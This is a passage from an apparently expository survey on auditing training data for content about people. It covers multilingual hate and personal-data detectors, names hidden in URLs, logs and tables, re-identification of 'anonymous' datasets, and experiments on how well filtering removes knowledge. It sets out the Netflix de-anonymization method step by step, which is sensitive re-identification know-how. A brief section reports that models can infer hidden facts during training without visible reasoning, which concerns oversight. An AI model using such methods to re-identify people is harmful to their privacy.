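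| | English | Tamil–English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from English | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

The system allowed fewer hateful posts in Tamil than in English, but it was unsure about almost two thirds of all Tamil posts and sent them to review. Recall is excellent if reviewers read all of these posts, though doing so takes up their time. Many data filters instead keep whatever the classifier doesn't firmly flag, which would leave the hateful posts it was unsure about in the corpus.

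The mixed and Tamil posts were machine-generated, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the first batch for distorted meaning and other faults. The remaining posts may be tidier than posts written by people.

### A test in which Ukrainian did no worse

An October 2026 test of a commercial system gave a much better result. Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) sent 2,332 invented messages to Tuteliq Detect, a product of the company just mentioned. Half were harmful, including romance scams, bullying and attempts to recruit people to move stolen money. The languages included Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

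| Text | Messages | Recall | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian–Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian–English | 85 | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 83 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Recall in every Ukrainian and mixed group was at least as high as in English. The strongest evidence comes from 238 messages that existed in both languages. The system got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian, a difference that chance could easily produce.

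A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the test, and two language models, Claude and Gemini, wrote nearly all the messages. As a check, Tuzhykov also included 54 English messages written by a third model, Qwen. Recall on the harmful ones was 67.9% (19 of 28), so changing the model that wrote the English text lowered recall much more than changing the language did. The Qwen sample is small, but it suggests that the high scores partly reflect Claude's and Gemini's writing style.

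This test and the Tamil one disagree partly because they count differently. Tuzhykov counts a message as caught if the system recommends any action, including human review. By the same rule, the Tamil system caught 96.0% of hateful posts in English and 99.1% in Tamil. The difference is that Tuteliq Detect flagged very few harmless Ukrainian messages, while the Tamil system sent most Tamil posts, hateful or not, to a reviewer.

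The languages and detectors also differ. Ukrainian has far more text on the web than Tamil, and the Tamil system had learned about hate only from English examples. Scam messages usually ask for money, a code or secrecy, and such requests keep their meaning in translation better than insults that rely on a local stereotype. Rarity also matters, because a detector that produces a few false alarms in a balanced test can overwhelm its reviewers with them when the target is rare. Half of the Ukrainian messages were harmful, compared with about three in a thousand of the tweets.

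Small samples may explain some of the rest. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with the same 10% error rate in ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. They estimate that an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language to detect that one language is 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5. The mixed groups in the Ukrainian test had fewer than 100 messages each, so the differences among them mean little. By these estimates, the missing test of a subject filter would need a few hundred documents about people per language, written by native speakers.

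### Personal data in 25 languages

Personal-data detectors are more relevant to an audit of people. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated 13,427 records in 25 languages and nine scripts, with 51 kinds of personal detail. They tested five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 per language. Presidio, the detector used in the CommonPool audit, had an F1 score of 0.195 out of 1. GLiNER scored 0.320 and OpenAI's Privacy Filter 0.512. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 (0.597) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.636), did best overall and in all 25 languages.

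Language is only one reason for Presidio's low score. Larson and Leach had already found that it has no category for religion or health, and it detected 7% of the most sensitive details, which include both. GPT-4.1 detected 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 77%. Vats and colleagues warn that such details may be easier to spot in generated text than in real records, because generated records tend to state a religion or an illness outright.

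The records contain an average of 24 details each, so a detector that finds one in five details would still flag most records, which is enough for an audit. It would do much worse on a forum post that describes a quarrel between two sisters and gives no names, dates or numbers.

### Multilingual filters, translation and deletion

Developers have already run multilingual classifiers on entire training corpora. Apertus's developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese) and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. They left data in less common languages as it was, although their main multilingual source, FineWeb2, covers more than 1,800 language-script pairs.

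Removing a fixed 5% makes the amount deleted predictable but doesn't measure recall. If 20% of the Polish pages were toxic, the filter would leave at least three quarters of them. The Apertus developers didn't apply the filter to code or mathematics because they considered these already restricted by subject. An auditor who copied their design for a largely technical corpus would have to remove that exemption.

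Translating foreign text into English before scanning it lets the auditor use one well-tested English detector for every language. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million web documents, a 0.1% sample of the data in 100 languages. This took roughly 750 hours on H100 chips with a 32-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, the whole collection would take about 750,000 hours, more than 20 times the hours they used to train all their test models. An English corpus with little foreign text would need much less compute. If 1% of 100 million documents were foreign, translating them would take about 150 hours, provided that the language identifier had found them.

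Translation can also remove what a classifier is meant to detect. Tan and colleagues used a language model to translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil as extra training data, and their classifier got worse. They suspect the translations lost some of the toxicity. This matters less for an audit of human-related content, because a toned-down insult is still one person talking about another.

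Sabolčec and colleagues translated only the sample because they wanted to use it to train a classifier that could score new documents without translating them. They scored the English translations for quality with existing English classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original text. Even a version trained only on English selected better training data in 21 languages than rule-based filtering did. However, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that one classifier for Arabic selected data that gave slightly worse results than no filtering.

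Success at selecting good pages doesn't carry over directly to removing pages about people. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best 10% of documents in each language, and that selection can still make a fine corpus even if their classifier misses half of the good Romanian pages. But a subject filter that misses half of the Romanian pages about people leaves them in the training data.

The remaining option is to delete every line that an identifier doesn't confidently label as English. This needs no translator or foreign word list, but it removes some real English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer's false alarms included dialogue in dialect, and lines of formulas, chemical names or table entries contain few ordinary words that an identifier could recognise. The developers of *Dolma* (2024), an open English corpus, checked for this loss by running their identifier on spoken and written English from nine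 countries and counting how many documents different cut-offs would discard. A developer of a restricted corpus could run the same check on scientific text.

A stricter cut-off still lets through mixed lines that are mostly English and languages that the identifier confuses with English. A check for letters outside the Latin alphabet would catch Russian, Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari without any identifier, though it would need an exception for the Greek letters in equations. Hindi in Latin letters would pass that check, so the developer would still need an identifier trained on romanised text.

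## Personal data in tables, URLs and logs

Much of the text in a restricted corpus made from code, measurements and data files would be in short fields, such as table cells, web addresses and log entries. Detectors trained on sentences do badly on these fields even in English.

Presidio, the personal-data detector used in the CommonPool audit, finds details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, by matching patterns of characters. Names have no fixed format, so it finds them with named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels words as people, places or organizations, partly from the words around them. The table shows how an invented name loses that context outside a sentence.

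| Where the name occurs | Text | Cues for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Grace Baker asked the clinic for her results. | Capital letters, the verb "asked", the word "her" |
| URL | /patients/grace-baker/results | The word "patients" |
| Log line | 09:14:02 GET usr=gbaker 200 | The label "usr" |
| Column value | BAKER | None in the cell; the heading may be "last_name" or "f07" |

A list of first names would catch "grace" in the URL, but it would also flag pages about the grace period on a loan. A list of surnames can't show whether the cell "BAKER" is a name or an occupation.

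### A test on payment requests

In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) measured this effect on requests made through x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for web resources. Each request has three text fields: the resource's address, a description and a reason for the payment. Stantchev generated 2,000 sets of these fields from templates, put personal details in 722 of them, and ran Presidio in 42 configurations. He searched for each of six kinds of detail separately and for all six together. For each of these seven searches, he tested patterns alone and patterns plus a name recognizer at five confidence cut-offs.

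| Detail | Number in the test | Recall, patterns alone | Recall with the name recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bank account number (IBAN) | 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| US Social Security number | 85 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credit card number | 28 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 32 | 0.781 | 0.969 |
| Personal name | 321 | 0.000 | 0.551 |

Pattern matching found every email address, including those with the @ written as %40. With the recognizer added, Presidio missed 145 details, 144 of them names. Changing the confidence cut-off made almost no difference, so an auditor couldn't have fixed this by making the detector more sensitive.

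According to Stantchev, the recognizer reliably found five of the eleven name forms, all full names such as "Maria Garcia", when they appeared in descriptions. It generally missed the other six: "john-smith", "maria-garcia", "john_smith", "J.Smith", "Garcia, Maria" and "Aisha" on its own. The recall of 0.551 therefore depends heavily on how often each form occurs. It could be much lower for a corpus of web addresses and much higher for a corpus of descriptions.

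Stantchev invented the data, all of it in English, and deliberately chose difficult name forms. He is the paper's only author and also built the filter being tested. The filter is part of a toolkit named after his engineering company, PRESIDIO Group, which has no connection with Microsoft's Presidio. The low score for names makes the filter look bad, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain it. The perfect scores are more suspect, because templates tend to produce numbers in exactly the formats that the filter's patterns match. The paper also describes one detail per affected record but counts 875 details in 722 records, without explaining the difference.

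Stantchev suggests splitting web addresses at hyphens, underscores and full stops before running the recognizer, but did not test this. Splitting would turn "john-smith" into "john smith", which still has no capitals and no sentence around it.

### Shorthand and missing labels

Poor grammar alone doesn't seem to make names much harder for software to find. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested the same name recognizer, the large English model from the spaCy software library, on 560 messy texts. Some had typing errors or no punctuation, and others used shorthand such as "nm: John addr: 123 Main NY ph: 212-555-0123". Recall for names was 0.951, compared with 0.967 on 100 tidy texts. In the examples they print, many names still have capitals and a space between first name and surname, and Zafar and Nowaczyk think the capitals helped. Names in web addresses usually appear without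 capitals, the space or a surrounding sentence. Neither test removed these one at a time, so it's unclear which loss matters most.

Places were much harder to find than names in the messy texts. The recognizer's recall for places fell from 0.725 to 0.457, partly because the software that filled in the templates had invented towns such as "Salaston". Recall for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell even further, from 0.938 to 0.471. However, the model often gave the town as part of a longer street address, which was scored as a miss even though an auditor would accept it. Fixed formats held up well again, and Presidio found every Social Security number and every IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network).

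A missing label also makes a detail harder to find. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, had a language model write about 17,000 short texts, each containing a known personal detail. Some texts named the kind of detail, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and others left it out, as in "Order was delivered to 209011". For the simplest texts, leaving out the label raised the share in which a detector found no personal data from 3% to 12% for Presidio, from 22% to 39% for Piiranha, and from 54% to 91% for StarPII, which its developers had trained on computer code. Across all the texts, the three detectors found none 28% of the time.

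In a table, the heading that labels a value may be thousands of rows above it, so if a program splits a long file into pieces before scanning it, most of the pieces will have no headings.

Logs do have labels, but each program uses its own. *SDLog* (2025) reports that large software systems produce 120 to 200 million log lines an hour, and argues that fixed patterns work poorly because sensitive details appear in so many formats. Its developers annotated 32,000 lines from different systems and trained a model to find details such as user identifiers and system paths. An auditor could do the same, but would need new annotations for programs whose logs look different.

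### Classifying whole columns

In a table, a detector can use information that a sentence lacks. The values in a column are normally all of the same kind, the column has a name, and the other columns indicate what the table is about. In *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025) asked GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, whether each column in a dataset held personal data. For each column, they gave the model the dataset's title and description, the column's name, the names of the other columns and the ten most frequent values.

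They compared it with Presidio and with CASSED, a much smaller language model trained to classify columns. CASSED's input includes a column's name and some of its values but nothing about the rest of the table. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a system's recall on personal columns and its recall on other columns, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Collection | Columns | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
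|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI (mostly synthetic) | 6,272 | 0.791 | 0.996 | 0.764 |
| Kaggle (finance and shopping) | 246 | 0.299 | 0.481 | 0.910 |
| OpenML (mixed subjects) | 258 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.968 |
| MIMIC-Demo-Ext (hospital records) | 163 | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.852 |

CASSED was almost perfect on DeSSI, the collection used to train it, but no better than guessing on the Kaggle and OpenML tables. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns specific to DeSSI.

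The individual errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4o classed three columns as personal that CASSED classed as non-personal: "Cabin" (C103) and "Ticket" (374910) in a table of *Titanic* passengers, and "Reason Absence" (numbers such as 26 and 19) in a table of staff absences. CASSED also missed a hospital column named "marital_status" with the values MARRIED and DIVORCED, although the name and values should have been enough to identify it as personal.

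GPT-4o did worse when the column names were uninformative. It missed a column of email addresses under the heading "kzwwskxzgjgc" and a column of Croatian identity numbers under "oib.1". In some tables it also classified "userid" and "customer_id.13" as non-personal. That error would be serious in an audit, because a column of user numbers is often the only sign that a log is about people.

Several features of the test favoured GPT-4o. One of the researchers labelled the columns in the last three collections by hand, using the context of each dataset, which only GPT-4o received. GPT-4o had probably also been trained on the *Titanic* table and others like it, which are widely copied. Because GPT-4o always received the full context, the comparison doesn't separate the value of context from the advantage of a far larger model. Despite these advantages, Agisha Ntwali and colleagues consider GPT-4o's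 rate of missed personal columns too high for practical use. With a balanced accuracy of 0.852 on the hospital records, it could have missed up to about 30% of the personal columns.

*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) compares two ways of using language models to find sensitive columns in tables. In one, the model judges the columns directly from the full table. In the other, it first detects what type of data each column holds, then judges the column in context. The direct method missed more sensitive columns, so context works better when it is added to a detector than when it replaces one.

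Automated search can find personal data in databases. *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026) reports recall between 86.7% for email addresses and 96.1% for phone numbers, and high recall for names. The figures count distinct details, so a phone number that occurs in fifty rows counts once. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a database contains information about people, but it doesn't show how many of the fifty rows a filter would remove.

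### Releases without names

Even if a detector found every name, address and number and the developer deleted them all, a lot of information about individuals could remain. It remained in several large datasets that companies released after this sort of cleaning.

In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by 657,000 users, replacing each user's account name with a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, traced one number to its user by reading the searches listed under it. The user had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. Such records can also mislead. Arnold had searched for "hand tremors" and "bipolar", but said she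 often looked up illnesses for worried friends.

A keyword list would work fairly well on the AOL data, because people search in words. An auditor also wouldn't need to identify the searcher. User 7268042 typed "fear that spouse contemplating cheating", which describes somebody's worry even if no one can find out who typed it.

The Netflix data contained no such phrases. In October 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, released 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each rating had a date, and Netflix had removed everything it considered identifying. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method has three steps.

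1. Take a few films that the person is known to have rated, with approximate ratings and dates.
2. Score every record in the data by how closely it matches, giving more weight to films that few people have rated.
3. Accept the best record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

They tested the method by taking the known films from records in the data itself. Eight ratings identified 99% of subscribers, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days identified 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight identified 84% if the films were outside the 500 most rated. This condition is easy to meet, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

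Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted ratings on IMDb, a public film website. It matched two of them, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate. They could not confirm the matches with the two people, and a sample this small doesn't show how many subscribers were exposed. Two acquaintances provided firmer evidence by supplying their own rating histories. Both were in the data, and Netflix had changed at most one of 306 ratings for one and five of 229 for the other.

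de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied data with no opinions in it at all, only the places where phones had been. They had 15 months of records for 1.5 million people, with locations given by the hour and to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the 1/10 power of the resolution. Read as a simple power law, this means that data ten times coarser would keep about 79% of its uniqueness.

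A person can be unique in a dataset without being named. An attacker still needs four places and times from another source, such as dated photographs, and the study measured only whether four would be enough. The percentage also varies with the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, and further points raised this only to about 80%. The percentage was higher in data from Japan. *YJMob100K* introduced 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in an unnamed city, and *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that one point singles out about 13% of them, two points about 97%, and three or more nearly everyone. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) cites a similar result for card payments, where four known points made 90% of people unique.

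### Why a few points are enough

Each known fact about a person rules out most of the other records. If one subscriber in a thousand has rated an obscure film, knowing that somebody rated it cuts the 480,189 candidates to about 480. If the two audiences were unrelated, a second, equally obscure film would leave less than one other person on average. People who like one obscure film often like similar ones, so in practice the second film rules out fewer candidates.

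Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a bound that allows for such overlaps. Suppose no other record in the data matches more than a share q of a person's entries. If an attacker knows m of those entries, picked at random, then a wrong record matches all of them with a probability of at most q multiplied by itself m times. For N records:

expected number of wrong matches ≤ N × qᵐ

With 480,189 records and a q of 0.1, eight known entries give at most 0.005 wrong matches. If the dataset were ten times larger, one more known entry would bring wrong matches back to that level. Making a dataset larger therefore does little to protect the people in it, and *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reaches the same conclusion for phone records.

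The bound depends on q being small, which is usual when people choose from a long list. Netflix subscribers could pick from thousands of films, and each had rated only a small fraction of them. For most subscribers, no one else in the dataset had rated even a moderately similar set of films. A table with few possible values, such as one that gives only each person's sex and age in years, would contain many identical rows.

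Uniqueness matters to an audit for a different reason than in privacy law: a record that can single out one person among half a million must contain a good deal of information about that person's habits. Netflix published its ratings so that contestants could use what people had liked before to predict what they would like next.

### Judging a table by its source and columns

None of the detectors described above could recognize the Netflix data from its values. For example, the invented row "8841, 553, 4, 2005-09-06", which has a similar format, could mean that subscriber 8841 gave film 553 four stars, or that sensor 8841 at weather station 553 reported a reading of 4. Only the table's origin and column definitions can show which meaning is correct, as with the click log about Meera's ring.

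In a short check, the auditor establishes what event produces a row and what each identifier stands for. If an identifier stands for a person, or for something that one person carries or uses, and the rows record what happened to it over time, the table is a behavioural record. One decision covers the whole table, so classifying 100 million ratings takes no more work than classifying a hundred. Even an expensive language model is affordable if it runs only once per column.

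This approach depends on readable headings, which many tables lack. *Columbo* (2025) describes software that expands abbreviated column names into full words. An earlier tool for the same task got 81.5% of names right on a public test set, but only 63% to 74% on tables from companies, a university and a scientific archive. The public set was easier because its creators had made up many of the abbreviations, but a scientific corpus would contain the harder kind.

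A correct definition can also lead an auditor to the wrong decision. The identifiers in a published set of New York taxi journeys stood for vehicles, but *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how researchers recovered the taxi numbers and so exposed the drivers. Press photographs that showed the numbers then made it possible to trace celebrities' journeys. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues give the example of a "Device Number" column in a list of computers, which seems to be about equipment but can be linked to employees through another table that records who has which computer. An auditor who sees only the first table has no reason to flag the column.

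Household electricity readings raise a similar difficulty. They come from a meter and are recorded in kilowatt-hours, but they show when the occupants get up and when they go on holiday. A strict rule would treat data from any instrument in a home, car or pocket as behavioural records, which would exclude some data needed for a model of power grids.

A table from an impersonal source can still contain personal data. A turbine's maintenance log, for example, may consist of temperatures and pressures, with a notes column in which one technician complains about another. The auditor should therefore run an ordinary text detector on every column that contains free text, whatever the table's source. Tables with no documentation are the hardest to handle because their values and headings do not show what they record. A cautious developer would hold them back.

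## Training experiments on what filtered data still teaches

A missed table or paragraph matters only if the model learns from it. Researchers can test this by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their abilities. If the model trained on filtered data still has some ability in the removed subject, the filter may have missed some content. But the model may also have inferred the material from permitted data, or guessing may have raised its test score.

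### Filters that work despite their errors

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without their biology filter. They made the models just capable enough for the unfiltered one to score about 50% on a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The other hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

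The filtered models scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. They did worse than the unfiltered model when the options were visible, but some safeguards added after training lowered scores further. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge on 53 non-biology subjects or on tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject using 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, far longer than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. This suggests that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models rather than just making it hard to reach. But the filtered models could still use a fact about the subject if it was in the prompt.

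Another experiment shows why a score above chance doesn't prove that the filter missed something. The researchers expected scores to fall further when they trained models on documents with deliberately false biology, but scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

Whatever the filter missed was therefore too little to raise a model of this size above chance on the harder test. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't count the missed documents, so their result doesn't show how much a filter can miss before a model scores above chance.

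### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, partly because GPT-2 had learned some French from scraps of French text in English pages. They tried to remove medicine from an educational web corpus while keeping related subjects such as biology.

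A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and its training loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Rathi and Radford tested two ways to stop a model from learning from flagged tokens. Suppose a classifier flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch".

- With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged words, but its errors in predicting them don't count towards the loss. It gets no direct practice at producing the phrase, though it can still use it to predict "before lunch" and may learn something about its meaning that way.
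- With token removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model never reads the phrase. The cost is that the remaining sentence makes less sense.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical text. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering.

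These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data along with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million parameters, which is within the range of sizes they trained. Their smallest model had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure for token removal seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data.

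Filtering the training data also lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to near chance. When asked common health questions, models trained with token filtering gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

The slowdown grew with model size, whereas in the PaLM experiments removing translations hurt the larger model less. These results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one, and the filtered models fell further behind as they grew, even though their medical predictions still improved. A developer who wants a model to know almost nothing about people should therefore look at its absolute ability as well as the slowdown.

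Rathi and Radford also used linear probes to check whether the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. However, they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers think the models were mainly separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. So finding "text about people" with a probe in a model trained on a restricted corpus isn't, by itself, good evidence that the model understands people.

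### Random errors and blind spots

Rathi and Radford tested imperfect filters by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random, so that some medical tokens stayed and some harmless ones went. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is:

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The best classifier had an accuracy of 0.89 against the reference labels, so flipping 5% of its labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the error rate was high.

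Lowering the classifier's cut-off partly compensated for weak labels. The filter then removed more of the medical text, but also more harmless text. Larger models could still learn most of the harmless material from the remaining data, so aggressive filtering worked better for them, though it somewhat reduced general performance.

Random errors are a poor model of a filter's blind spots. If a filter misses 10% of medical tokens independently, a phrase of ten medical tokens survives whole about once in ten billion times. If it instead misses every document in a format that holds 10% of the medical text, all the phrases in those documents survive, along with the sentences around them. Recall is 90% in both cases, but in the second a model can still learn from complete passages.

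The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering may be closer to the effect of a blind spot, because a document filter leaves whole medical sentences in the pages it keeps. But all of that filter's input was in a form it could process. Lowering the cut-off does little to fix a blind spot, because a classifier that classifies base64 as harmless noise may score it well below any usable threshold.

A blind spot could also do less harm than the same amount of randomly missed text, because the format may be hard for the model to read or may cover only a narrow range of subjects. An experiment could test this by leaving the same number of medical tokens in two corpora, scattered at random in one and concentrated in a single language or encoding in the other. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn dangerous abilities from a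 few missed samples, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Naming a city from its distances

Even a perfect filter can leave data from which a model can infer what was removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and hidden ones, which had names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, and the distances included random errors of up to 200 kilometres. No training example identified City 50337, but the fine-tuned model could answer that it was Paris. Across five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time.

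This was one of five tasks, each with a different latent variable to infer.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The city's name | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but some real signal |
| Functions | One input and output, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, here "divide by 3 and round down" | Right for most simple rules |
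| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two of five rules produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from many training examples. Each example contained only one flip, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Every model favoured the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to identify which coin was used to train 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models.

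The models seem to have drawn these inferences during training. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without this training, it did no better than the baseline on the city, coin and parity tasks. A developer reading a trained model's output would therefore see no reasoning that leads to the answer.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable because results varied between training runs and with the wording of questions. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to use it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave it, so these older models' failures are weak evidence about current ones.

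The city task also depended on what the model had learned in earlier training. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as the more famous Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only very well-known cities. They also told the model throughout training and testing that a GPS company had replaced real city names with codes, which indicated what sort of answer to look for.

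A model trained on a restricted corpus would have less of this background. From the earlier log of Meera's purchases and returns, it might learn that user 8841 often changes her mind, but it couldn't call her indecisive if it had never seen the word. If the audit also missed a few pages of ordinary prose, those might supply the vocabulary, and the model could learn more from the log and the prose together than from either alone.

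### Where such inference fails

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) got much weaker results in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They taught models facts about invented people with names such as "XenoGlimmer", then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model with 13 billion parameters answered correctly.

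| Facts in the training data | Question | Chance | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years of A and B | Were A and B born in the same year? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| A's birth year; A and B were born in the same year | When was B born? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| A and B were born in the same year; so were A and C | Were B and C born in the same year? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

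The model had learned the individual facts, since training continued until it could recall more than 90% of them. Putting related facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped. When the researchers trained the model to state both birth years before comparing them, accuracy on the first question rose to 93.5%. The same method failed on the other two questions because the model couldn't recall which person shared a birth year with which.

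Hu and colleagues also taught the model birth years in English, along with each name's translation into another language, then asked for the birth years in that language. The model answered 9.6% correctly on average across nine languages, compared with 5% by chance. Accuracy was highest in German, at 18.0%, perhaps because the invented German names resemble the English ones ("XenoSchimmer"). A fact learned in one language doesn't automatically become available in another, even though languages may have a similar layout inside a model, as the alignment experiments suggested.

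Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Treutlein and colleagues supplied about 5,000 examples for each city, all pointing to one famous answer. Hu and colleagues used smaller models, and each of their questions depended on a link between two people who were new to the model, so there was no familiar answer to find. For an audit, this suggests that many weak traces of the same thing are a greater risk than two facts that a reader would have to combine. Behavioural records often pose this greater risk because they list hundreds of actions by the same person.

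Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on outdated bird names sometimes adopt a persona from an earlier century (cited in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). A list of bird names would pass almost any audit for text about people, yet training on it sometimes changed how the models presented themselves. The models must already have known how people wrote in that century, so the list can't have taught them the whole persona.

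### Unsafe pictures from a "0% unsafe" collection

Image generators have also been used to test whether an unwanted ability comes from content that a filter missed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as nudity, violence and weapons. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled the training images and scored 10,000 pictures from each model, generated from 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones.

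| Training images labelled unsafe | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Unsafe pictures, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |

Filtering helped, but the model trained on the 0% collection still produced many unsafe pictures when prompts asked for them. This could be because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images, so the researchers tested that explanation in two ways.

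First, Friedrich and colleagues ran three other classifiers on the images that LlavaGuard had passed. A majority of the three classified 1.0% of the images as unsafe, and all three classified 0.1% as unsafe. They consider this far too little to explain the result. Their own experiment weakens that argument, because adding 1.2% of labelled unsafe images raised the output rate by 4 percentage points.

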